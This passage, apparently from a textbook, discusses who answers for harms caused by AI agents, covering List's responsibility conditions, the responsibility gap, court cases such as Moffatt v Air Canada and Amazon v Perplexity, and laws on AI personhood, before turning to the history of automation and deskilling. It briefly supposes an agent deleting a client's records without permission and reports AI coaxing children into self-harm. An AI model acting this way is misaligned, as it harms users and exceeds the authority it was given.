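If the board votes on safety and legality separately and follows the results, the company sells the product, although two of its three directors, B and C, think it shouldn't. If the product then hurts someone, it seems unfair to blame B and C and inadequate to blame only A. List and Pettit conclude that the company can be responsible for something beyond what its members are responsible for.

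List gives three conditions for holding any entity responsible. It must be an agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and can respond to those judgements. It must have, or be able to get, the information it needs to assess those choices. It must also have enough control to carry out what it decides. A company can meet these conditions if its board discusses the ethics of a sale, receives safety reports and has the power to stop production. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them too.

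A language-model agent can already write that deleting a customer's records without permission is wrong. To meet List's conditions, it would also have to act on that judgement, even when a user rewords the request or when deletion is the quickest way to finish a task. Only experiments can show whether a given system is this reliable.

The comparison with corporations is weakest for sanctions. A fine reduces a company's profits, which gives shareholders a reason to replace the managers, so the managers have a reason to behave better. A language-model agent has no shareholders or bank account. A legislature could require one to carry insurance or hold funds, but people would supply the money, and a fine would work only by changing what those people did.

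*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) argues that courts could treat a strong AI, one able to act like a human being in the relevant respects, as a legal person if it performed well enough in contexts such as owning property and making contracts. For most of these purposes, it wouldn't matter whether the AI really thought or only acted as if it did. An AI that lacked ultimate value could still be a legal person because it could bear duties or make contracts. This kind of legal personhood would be an administrative arrangement and wouldn't imply that anyone could wrong the machine.

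### The responsibility gap

Current systems may cause harm without meeting List's conditions, and it can be unclear which person deserves the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes nobody does. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she could control it and knew enough about how it would behave. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it works. The operator is to blame if she ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is to blame if the machine departs from its specification.

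A machine that learns during use has no such fixed specification. Imagine a hospital lift that learns to shorten the average wait and, after some months, begins leaving the quiet top floor until last. A patient there waits too long for surgery. No programmer wrote a rule to do this, and no operator knew that the lift had learned one. The lift cannot deserve blame either. Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them. In *Persona Ex Machina*, Mejia (2025) makes the corresponding legal claim that the more autonomous machines are, the less anyone can impute their actions to owners and users.

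The usual reply is that makers and users can fill the gap by taking responsibility for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. The lift's designers could not have predicted this rule, but they knew that the lift would develop rules they had not written. They could have set a maximum wait, tested the lift on rare patterns of calls, or arranged for an alarm to sound when a patient was stranded. If they did none of this, they are to blame for carelessness, as is someone who lets an unfamiliar dog off the lead in a playground. Johnson similarly argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not on the technology alone.

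Legislators can also impose liability without proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software as well as physical goods. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, so the manufacturer is answerable for that learning and cannot use it as an excuse.

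These replies deal with most of Matthias's cases, but not all. If the lift's designers took every reasonable precaution, making them pay would compensate the patient without showing that they deserved blame. That may be acceptable, since people also suffer accidents for which nobody is to blame. It would be worse to blame whichever operator happened to be nearest. With language-model agents, the practical difficulty is often that too many parties could be responsible. One company trains the model, another builds the harness, and a customer writes the instructions, so a victim may struggle to prove whose contribution mattered.

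### Software as an instrument in law

In law, "agent" has a narrower meaning than in philosophy or engineering. An agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does when she negotiates a lease for a client. A program doesn't meet this definition, whatever its goals, because it isn't a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises US common law, and courts often follow it although they don't have to. Its commentary describes computer programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument.

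This rule can be harder on users than one that treated the program as an agent. Suppose a manager tells an employee to order ten chairs and the employee orders a thousand. The company may escape the contract if the employee had no authority to place such an order and the seller had no good reason to think otherwise. The seller can then pursue the employee. If a purchasing program makes the same error, the company has no employee whose authority it can deny, so it may have to argue instead that the seller knew the order was a mistake.

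When both sides trade by computer, it is hard to say what anyone knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded with an automatic program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut part of its system off from outside prices, and the usual offers disappeared from the exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, for times when there were too few offers to calculate a price. Quoine's platform was automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether at that price on their behalf. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

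A court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. No human knew about these trades as they happened, so the majority of the judges examined the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only someone acting by mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had done neither, and had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when the market was thin. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

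The trial judge had emphasised that the programs were deterministic and did only what people had programmed them to do, and he compared them to a kitchen blender. For a program like that, it makes sense to examine what the programmer knew, because his reasons explain the price. The developers' knowledge would explain much less about a language-model agent that negotiated its own prices, since they might never have thought about ether. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the prices, a question that could apply to either kind of program.

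*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) could be decided without examining how the airline's chatbot worked. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's application and later argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

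Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected the idea because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. But the airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

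### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Quoine and Air Canada each had to answer for their own systems. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, Amazon objects to software that Perplexity made and that acts for customers. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, and MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes it comparing Perplexity to an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law.

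In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had permission from the users, but not from Amazon, to enter the accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put her order on hold, and cancelled it on 4 August.

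The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and her computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims against Perplexity under either law.

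The federal law applies to "whoever" gains access, which the judges took to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But calling the Assistant a tool could not settle the case, because a tool can have more than one user. The route the messages took mattered more. The judges distinguished an earlier case that Facebook won because the defendant in that case had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook directly.

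The judges also relied on the Assistant's limits, noting that it "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). According to Cooley, they left open a different result for an agent with greater autonomy, or for a company that exercised more control over its agent. More autonomy can make a system more of an agent on Dung's profile, but in this court it might only move responsibility from the user to the company.

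The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments that accompany McCarthy's article, doubts that this line will be easy to find, because nobody yet knows how much a company can do to help its users before it becomes the legally relevant actor. He adds that if the users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

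MLex (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing and warned of the "rogue actions" of AI agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and in it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, on similar grounds. The August ruling concerned only the temporary order and left the suit undecided. The judges had expressly declined to rule on contract or other legal wrongs.

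### Statutes on AI persons and AI excuses

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's reasons for proposing the law included cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

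The section leaves other defences in place. Suppose a company's agent deletes a client's files. The company can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it can still offer evidence that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the client was partly at fault. A developer who can't argue that her system acted by itself might therefore still win by arguing that its learning made the harm unforeseeable. That is essentially Matthias's argument, so the statute only partly closes the responsibility gap he described.

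Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah did so between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Its sponsors were reacting partly to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and to attempts to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no further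 passage after April.

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, criticises these measures in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He shares the concern that companies might shift liability onto their software, but objects that none of the laws or bills he surveys has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new evidence. Oklahoma's legislators could have denied AI personhood for ten years and then required a new vote.

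His objection is strongest against proposals like Ohio's. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Legislators can decide who counts as a legal person, as they do when they let people form companies, but passing a law cannot make a system incapable of feeling. Denying personhood also does not settle who should pay for a particular harm, since it only removes the software from the list of possible defendants.

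### An agent in fact and an instrument in law

A system could pass every descriptive test for agency and still be an instrument in law, because animals already have roughly that status. A dog pursues goals, changes its methods when they fail, and has its own survival at stake, yet the law treats it as property, and its owner may have to pay if it bites someone. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* presents a choice between treating AI like a tool and treating it like an animal, and favors the first. The two options are closer for liability than this suggests, because a person answers for the harm under both.

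Whether such a status is right is a separate question. Legal systems that classed enslaved people as property were unjust, although they too made owners answer for some of what those people did. Enslaved people could judge and answer for their own actions, and they had lives that their owners could harm. Those facts suggest that it could also be wrong to class a machine as an instrument if it met List's conditions for responsibility or had interests of its own. The prediction and adaptation tests establish neither. An agent that repairs a website flexibly and persistently has shown that it can pursue a goal, but not that it can answer for its choices or be wronged.

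The law also doesn't have to grant a machine all the rights of a legal person at once. Forrest, writing in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, notes that legal personhood has always had gradations, and she thinks advanced AI may come to deserve some ethical consideration. Legislators could again follow the law on animals, making owners liable for what a machine does while forbidding them to treat it cruelly.

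The rule that people answer for their instruments is fairest when they can effectively control those instruments. If a user cannot understand what an agent is doing, or cannot stop it in time, making her pay will compensate the victim but do little to prevent further accidents. It may then be better to hold the company that designed the agent liable, because it can change the design.

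## Separating planning from execution: the debate over automation and deskilling

How much control people have over a machine depends partly on how their employer arranges the work around it. Deskilling, a fall in the skill a job requires, often begins when the employer splits a job, giving the planning to managers, engineers or a machine and the rest to people with less training. These people cost less, are easier to replace and have fewer decisions to make.

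A machine can also take over the simple parts of a job and leave the planning to the worker, so the job requires more skill than before. Since the 1830s, economists, historians and sociologists have argued about which outcome is more common. They have also argued about whether employers choose machines to save money or to gain control over their workers.

### Babbage's principle

Adam Smith had argued that dividing work makes people faster. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, pointed out that it saves money even if nobody works faster. A craftsman who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and his employer pays him at that rate even for the easiest part. By dividing the job, the employer can buy only as much skill as each part needs.

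Suppose a chair takes ten hours to make. Two of those hours, spent cutting the joints, need a craftsman who earns £30 an hour. Anyone could do the other eight hours of sanding and varnishing for £12 an hour. If the craftsman makes the whole chair, the labour costs 10 × £30 = £300. If he cuts only the joints and a labourer does the rest, it costs 2 × £30 + 8 × £12 = £156. A workshop that used to employ five craftsmen can now make the same number of chairs with one craftsman and four labourers. The craftsman who stays may earn as much as before, but the average wage in the workshop has fallen from £30 to £15.60 an hour.

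Babbage's example was pin-making, in which daily pay ranged from 4½ pence to 6 shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the pins. Babbage calculated that if this man did every step himself, at the same speed as the other workers, the pins would cost more than three and a half times as much to make.

Charles Babbage thought the division of labor applied equally well to mental work. After the Revolution, the French government wanted an enormous set of mathematical tables, and Adam Smith's account of pin-making gave Gaspard de Prony the idea of manufacturing them the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight competent ones turned the formulas into numbers. Between sixty and eighty other people then did the calculations, using only addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those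 who did. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace this whole last group, since it would only need to add and subtract.

### Ure, Marx and the self-acting mule

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who toured the English cotton mills, valued machines for another reason. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he praised the self-acting mule as a means of disciplining workers. A spinning mule draws out and twists cotton fibres as a carriage moves away from rollers, then winds up the yarn as the carriage returns. On earlier mules, a skilled spinner pushed the carriage back and guided the winding by hand, so a strike by a few spinners could stop a mill. Mill owners tired of strikes asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that would do this work by itself, and he built one. Ure concluded that when capital makes use of science, "the refractory hand of labour will always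 be taught docility".

The self-acting mule took over the most difficult part of spinning, but the historian William Lazonick showed in a 1979 article that mill owners in Lancashire kept adult men in charge of the new machines. The owners found these "minders" useful because they recruited and supervised the assistants who joined broken threads. The minders formed strong unions, and they kept their bargaining power and fairly good pay long after the machine had removed much of the skill from their job.

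Karl Marx quoted Ure often in *Capital* (1867) and accepted much of his description, though not his approval. Marx wrote that a craft worker uses a tool, while a factory worker serves a machine and becomes its living "appendage". The machine sets the pace and order of the work and takes over the skill of handling the tool. Marx also quoted Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but observed that factory owners with such machinery had lengthened the working day.

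In notes published as *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx lists three reasons besides machinery why goods became cheaper in large workshops: discipline, shared buildings and tools, and bulk buying of raw materials. He adds that spinning and weaving machines developed from ancient tools without any further division of the work. So an employer doesn't always have to simplify a job, as de Prony did, before a machine can take it over.

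### Bright's plants and Braverman's thesis

In the 1950s many managers assumed that automated factories would need more skilled workers. James Bright of Harvard Business School studied 13 of the most automated production systems in the United States and reported the results in *Automation and Management* (1958). He ranked equipment on a scale of 17 levels. At level 1, a worker uses her bare hands. At level 4 she guides a power tool, and at level 5 the tool runs through a fixed cycle without her. From level 9 the machine measures something about the work, and from level 12 it changes its own behaviour in response, as a thermostat does.

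A worker who drills holes in metal plates has more to learn when she moves from a hand drill to a powered one that she guides herself, because the machine is fast and can easily spoil the plate. Once the drill runs its own cycle, she mostly loads plates and watches. Once it measures each hole and corrects its own errors, she no longer has to judge whether the holes are right. Bright found this pattern across the plants he studied, where the skill required of operators rose over the early levels of mechanisation and then fell. Some plants needed electricians with more training, but the general rise in skill that managers had expected did not happen.

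Bright's curve is plausible, but he drew it from his own judgements of a few plants. It also describes only the machines' operators, so it would leave out an engineer who designed the drill's measuring system.

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, used Bright's findings in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the book that started the modern debate. Braverman argued that deskilling follows from the way employers buy labour. An employer pays for a worker's time, which doesn't guarantee any particular amount of work. When only the machinist knows how long a job should take, he can largely set his own pace. A manager therefore has a reason to acquire the machinist's knowledge even if the wage stays the same.

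Braverman found the clearest statement of this programme in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an engineer who timed workers in American steel and machine shops around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to collect what workers knew, do the planning in a separate office, and give each worker written instructions. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," he wrote. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He thought machines extended it, because a manager can build the instructions into a machine instead of relying on workers to follow them. He expected the same separation in offices, where clerks had once understood a firm's whole business, and he believed that under capitalism it would gradually lower the skill of the working class as a whole.

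The deskilling thesis combines a claim about why employers automate with a claim about what happens to skill. These claims need separate evidence because an employer may want to deskill a job and fail, or may deskill it accidentally while trying to make a better product.

### Who programs the machine tool?

The best-known case study of employers' motives concerns machine tools, which cut metal into parts. On an ordinary milling machine in the 1940s, a machinist read the drawing, chose the order of the cuts and the speed of the tool, and turned the handles himself, watching and listening for trouble. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes two ways engineers automated this work.

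General Electric and other firms developed record-playback, a method of automating machine tools, just after the Second World War. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When someone played the tape back, the machine repeated the movements and cut another part.

The other was numerical control, in which nobody had to cut a first part. A programmer at a desk turned the drawing into a series of positions and speeds, and a punched tape carried these numbers to the machine. The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who was trying to make accurate templates for helicopter rotor blades. He won an Air Force contract in 1949 and hired engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help. The engineers soon took over the project and in 1952 demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine.

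Numerical control had a technical advantage. Some aircraft parts curve in so many directions at once that no machinist could cut a good one by hand, so there would have been nothing to record. The Air Force needed such parts and worried less about cost than most customers. It paid for much of the research, bought machines for its contractors and supported a programming language that required a large computer.

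But most machining is much simpler than that, and record-playback would have suited small workshops without computers. Noble argues that companies neglected it partly because it left the machinist in charge. One engineer told him that with record-playback the machinist would still control the speeds, the cuts and the output, while numerical control gave that power to management. Noble also says the engineers themselves preferred a method that was mathematically elegant and didn't depend on manual skill.

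Record-playback could also have displaced machinists. In *Player Piano* (1952), a novel by Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in public relations at General Electric, engineers record an expert machinist's movements and then no longer need him. A factory that made the same few parts for years could have done the same. Machinists would have kept their position only where new parts were introduced often enough to require new recordings.

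Many managers hoped that numerical control would let them replace machinists with people who only pressed buttons, but Noble found that this seldom worked well. Programs contained errors, tools wore down, and the metal varied in hardness. Someone had to notice these problems and slow or stop an expensive machine before it was damaged, so factories often kept skilled machinists at machines that were supposed to run without them. The machinists had lost the planning and much of the handwork, but their employers still relied on their judgement.

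At General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, a long dispute over how to grade and pay these jobs led to an experiment in 1968. The company gave a group of operators more responsibility for running their section, including work that had belonged to supervisors and programmers. Noble argues that managers ended the experiment in the 1970s to keep their authority, not because the operators had done badly.

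It is doubtful that this evidence proves the claim about motives. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, grants that Noble documents a wish to deskill, but objects that Noble doesn't show this wish mattered more than the machines' performance. The objection is fair for complex aircraft parts, which record-playback could not have produced. It is weaker against Noble's account of simpler work, and especially of Lynn, where managers took away the operators' new responsibilities without changing the machines.

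### The same machine in different factories

Factories with the same machines organise the work in different ways, so the technology does not determine how much skill a job needs. Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and their colleagues compared British and West German firms that used computer-controlled machine tools around 1980, matching them by size and by the number of identical parts they made at a time. Operators and foremen wrote or corrected the programs more often in the German firms than in the British ones, which more often left this to a separate planning office. German firms could draw on many workers who had completed apprenticeships, and their engineers and managers had often trained on the shop floor.

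The kind of production also affected who wrote the programs. A factory that makes ten copies of a part before changing to another needs a new program every few hours, so it is convenient if the operator can write one, while a factory that makes ten thousand copies can leave the programming to an office. Maryellen Kelley's survey of American plants, published in 1990, also found that operators wrote programs in some plants but not others, and more often in small ones. By then, a computer on the machine itself let operators edit programs, which had been impractical with punched tape.

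These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that automation affects skill the same way everywhere. They are weaker evidence against Braverman's account of employers' interests, because a manager may want to remove planning from the shop floor but decide that it would cost too much.

The sociologist Michael Burawoy questioned whether employers need to remove workers' discretion. In 1974 he took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, which he described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators earned more if they beat a quota, and they treated this as a game they called "making out". They worked fast on jobs with generous quotas, hid surplus pieces for bad days, and avoided reporting more than 140 per cent of the quota, in case management raised it. These small choices made a dull job more bearable and gave the operators a reason to work hard.

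Braverman deliberately left workers' attitudes out of his book. The operators in Burawoy's plant were still playing by rules that management had set, as a defender of Braverman could point out. But the plant also shows that an employer can sometimes get more work out of people by leaving them some discretion than by taking it all away.

### Did skill fall or rise?

Adler goes further than most critics and argues that Marx may have expected skill to rise. Marx wrote in *Capital* that modern industry keeps changing its methods and so needs people who can move between different kinds of work. He thought it must eventually replace the worker who performs a single task with a "totally developed individual". Braverman took this to mean that society would have to abolish capitalism first, but Adler points out that in the next paragraph Marx mentions technical schools, which were already appearing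 under capitalism. Marx also wrote that commercial clerks' wages fall "while their ability increases".

Adler reads Marx as treating deskilling as real but mostly local and temporary, and as dwelling on it because he was writing to persuade. This interpretation is possible, though Adler admits that much of the text seems to support the opposite view. Marx's expectations also matter less than what happened to workers' skills.

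Adler uses 1950 skill scores for each type of occupation to calculate that the average American job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. Professional and technical workers rose from 4.3% of the workforce to 14.5%, while farm labourers fell from 17.7% to 1.3%. The calculation gives each occupation the same score in both years, so it can't show deskilling within an occupation. But the sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed long-term studies and found that the skill content of occupations had, on average, stayed the same or risen slightly. Case studies are more divided. Of the 197 that Patricia Flynn examined, some supported Braverman and others contradicted him.

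Braverman had anticipated this kind of evidence. He argued that official statistics class factory machine operators as "semi-skilled" and farmhands as unskilled, so a country appears to gain skill whenever people leave farms for factories. Yet a farmhand who could plough, mend fences and look after animals may well have known more than an operator who had learned her job in a few weeks. This is a good reason to distrust part of the measured increase, but it does not account for the growth in the number of engineers, nurses and teachers.

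A 1967 American survey that Adler cites included 170 people who had been in the same job for five years and had seen their machines change. Of these, 53% thought the job now required more skill and 7% thought it required less. Almost half also felt they had more influence over their work, and 5% felt they had less. But an employer who deskills a job may replace the person doing it, and the sample would leave out anyone who had lost a job this way.

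### Hand and machine labour in the 1890s

It would be better to compare the same piece of work before and after mechanisation. In the 1890s the US Department of Labor collected almost exactly this information. Its agents visited modern factories and recorded each step in making a product, who did it and how long it took. They then found workshops that still made the same product by hand, or people who remembered how. One entry covers 100 pairs of men's lace-up shoes. A single shoemaker had once done every step from cutting the linings onwards.

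In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) matched 4,398 operations from 550 products across the two methods. They treated craft workers and the few white-collar workers as skilled, and machine operatives and labourers as less skilled. The table gives the average share of working time that skilled workers supplied.

| Operations | By hand | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 13% |
| Those that used powered machinery in the factory | 44% | 8% |
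| Those that did not | 43% | 18% |

This is strong evidence that deskilling happened. The last row shows that it also happened on a large scale where no powered machine took over the task. These figures give every operation equal weight. If longer operations get more weight, the fall is smaller but still large, from about 37% to 16%.

To estimate how much powered machinery contributed, Atack and colleagues had to account for factory owners choosing what to mechanise. They gave an expert on the history of technology a list of the verbs used to describe hand work, and asked which actions a machine could have performed by the end of the century. Machines could cut, sew and stitch but not oversee. Factory owners could not affect which actions machines were capable of, so comparing the two groups of verbs helps to separate the effect of the machinery from the owners' reasons for installing it.

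On this estimate, powered machinery made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. About 55% of the factory operations used it, and 35.7% of all operations lost skill, so its share of the total is

0.101 × 0.553 / 0.357 ≈ 0.16

or 16%. Even this may be too high. Overseeing is likely to remain a skilled job whether or not there are machines nearby, so some of the difference between the verbs may have nothing to do with power.

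The division of labour seems to have mattered more. The average worker performed 49% of the operations on a product in the hand workshops and 9% in the factories. In a slightly smaller sample, this difference accounts for about 46% of the deskilling, and powered machinery for only 8%. Atack and colleagues don't claim that the 46% is a causal effect. Machines may also have made it worthwhile to divide the work further, since running a machine took less time to learn than doing the same task by hand. Still, the result fits Babbage's explanation better than one based on steam power. Employers removed a great deal of skill from these jobs by giving each worker less of the product to make.

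The agents had looked for the most modern factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, so the figures probably exaggerate the change in manufacturing as a whole. The figures also leave out tasks that existed only in the factory, and most office work. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that nineteenth-century American manufacturing "hollowed out": the share of craft jobs fell, while the shares of white-collar jobs and of less skilled manual jobs both rose. In the economy as a whole, between 1850 and the early twentieth century, the share of low-skilled jobs fell, the share of middle-skilled jobs held steady and the share of high-skilled jobs grew, so the average job became more skilled even as the share of craft jobs in manufacturing declined.

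### Expert tasks and routine tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines a more recent case, the spread of computers, and begins with two American occupations that lost routine work to them. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, and inventory clerks calculated prices and compiled stock records. After computers took over these tasks, the accounting clerks were left mainly with solving problems, which needs training, and the inventory clerks with counting, weighing and shelving goods, which almost anyone can do.

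| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain automation's effects on inflation-adjusted pay and employment with a model in which each worker must be able to do every task in her job that a machine doesn't do. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can therefore enter the occupation. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, and competition pushes wages down. If it takes over easier tasks instead, the worker spends more of her time on work that few people can do, so her pay rises, but fewer people qualify for the job.

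Suppose one person in the chair workshop must make the whole chair, as the model requires. A machine that cuts the joints would let anybody make chairs at £12 an hour. A machine that sands and varnishes would leave only the joints, and a craftsman could cut enough of them for five chairs in ten hours. Babbage's employer could also split the job between two people, which the model rules out. Autor and Thompson assume that one worker does all of a job's tasks because splitting them up is often inconvenient. The nineteenth-century evidence suggests that this was a poor assumption for shoemaking, though it may be a better one for accounting.

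To test the model, they compared official descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 and identified which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated how expert each task was by the words in its description. An expert word is rare and used almost entirely in one field, as "elasticity" is in economics. Over a decade, an occupation whose tasks became more expert by a tenth of a standard deviation had about 2% higher wages and about 5% fewer workers than would otherwise be expected.

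This correlation might have other causes, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how the expertise of each occupation would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Wages rose where the calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss. The result for employment is weaker and becomes clear only when they leave out four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment collapsed. They also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks: each clerk may now do so much that firms need fewer of them.

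Their measure has an obvious weakness, because a job description can become more technical even when the job doesn't. But it can explain why similar machines raised pay in one office job and lowered it in another, which a simple count of automated tasks can't. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once had to know a city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which lowered wages and led to many more drivers. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson extend the argument to AI, which they expect to raise the barriers to entering some occupations and lower them for others.

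This makes it risky to assume that average skill will keep rising. Adler thought automation would tend to increase skill because engineers first automate what is technically easiest, which usually leaves people the tasks that are hardest to learn. He added in 1990 that intellectual and creative work was well beyond any machine. Language models now write software and prove theorems, so a machine may take the expert part of a job and leave a person with the rest.

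### Skill and control can move apart

None of these large datasets measures control. Atack and colleagues have data on workers' occupations, and Autor and Thompson have data on the tasks each job includes, but neither source shows who decides how to do the work or how fast. Surveys that measure control directly have found that skill requirements and control can move in opposite directions. In Britain, Duncan Gallie, Alan Felstead and Francis Green found that jobs required more qualifications and training in 2001 than in the early 1990s, while employees reported less say over how they did their tasks.

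Numerical control helps explain how this can happen. A machinist running a programmed machine might need more training than before, because the job requires understanding programs and electronics as well as metal, even though someone in an office has already decided on every cut. Adler describes something similar in automated chemical plants, where operators need a lot of training and have a lot of responsibility but may still be bored. He suggests that this would not have troubled Marx much in his later years, because Marx had come to think that people would find freedom mainly outside work. But free time does not satisfy an operator who wants a say in how the plant runs.

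A job can also come to require less skill without giving the worker less control. A self-employed taxi driver who follows a navigation program needs to know less than earlier drivers did, but she can still decide when to work and which passengers to accept. If she later joins a service whose software assigns her passengers and sets her fares, she loses those decisions too, although her driving requires as much skill as before.

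## How operators lose skills they no longer practise

A job can require as much skill as ever while the person doing it slowly loses that skill. Airlines still expect pilots to be able to fly without an autopilot, although the autopilot now does most of the flying. A pilot whose ability has faded may not find out until the autopilot disconnects.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them from an industrial plant. The designer automates every task she can and leaves the operator the ones that are too hard to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argues that a person who mostly watches becomes worse at taking over.

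An experienced operator who has to raise the temperature in a chemical reactor makes a few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and then corrects too much, so the temperature swings above and below the target. Bainbridge thought the experienced operator's sense of how far to turn the control, and when, was especially likely to fade without practice. After years of watching an automatic controller, she may perform like a beginner, and she may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections.

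The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge asks her readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have ignored since. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine has to act before she has that knowledge.

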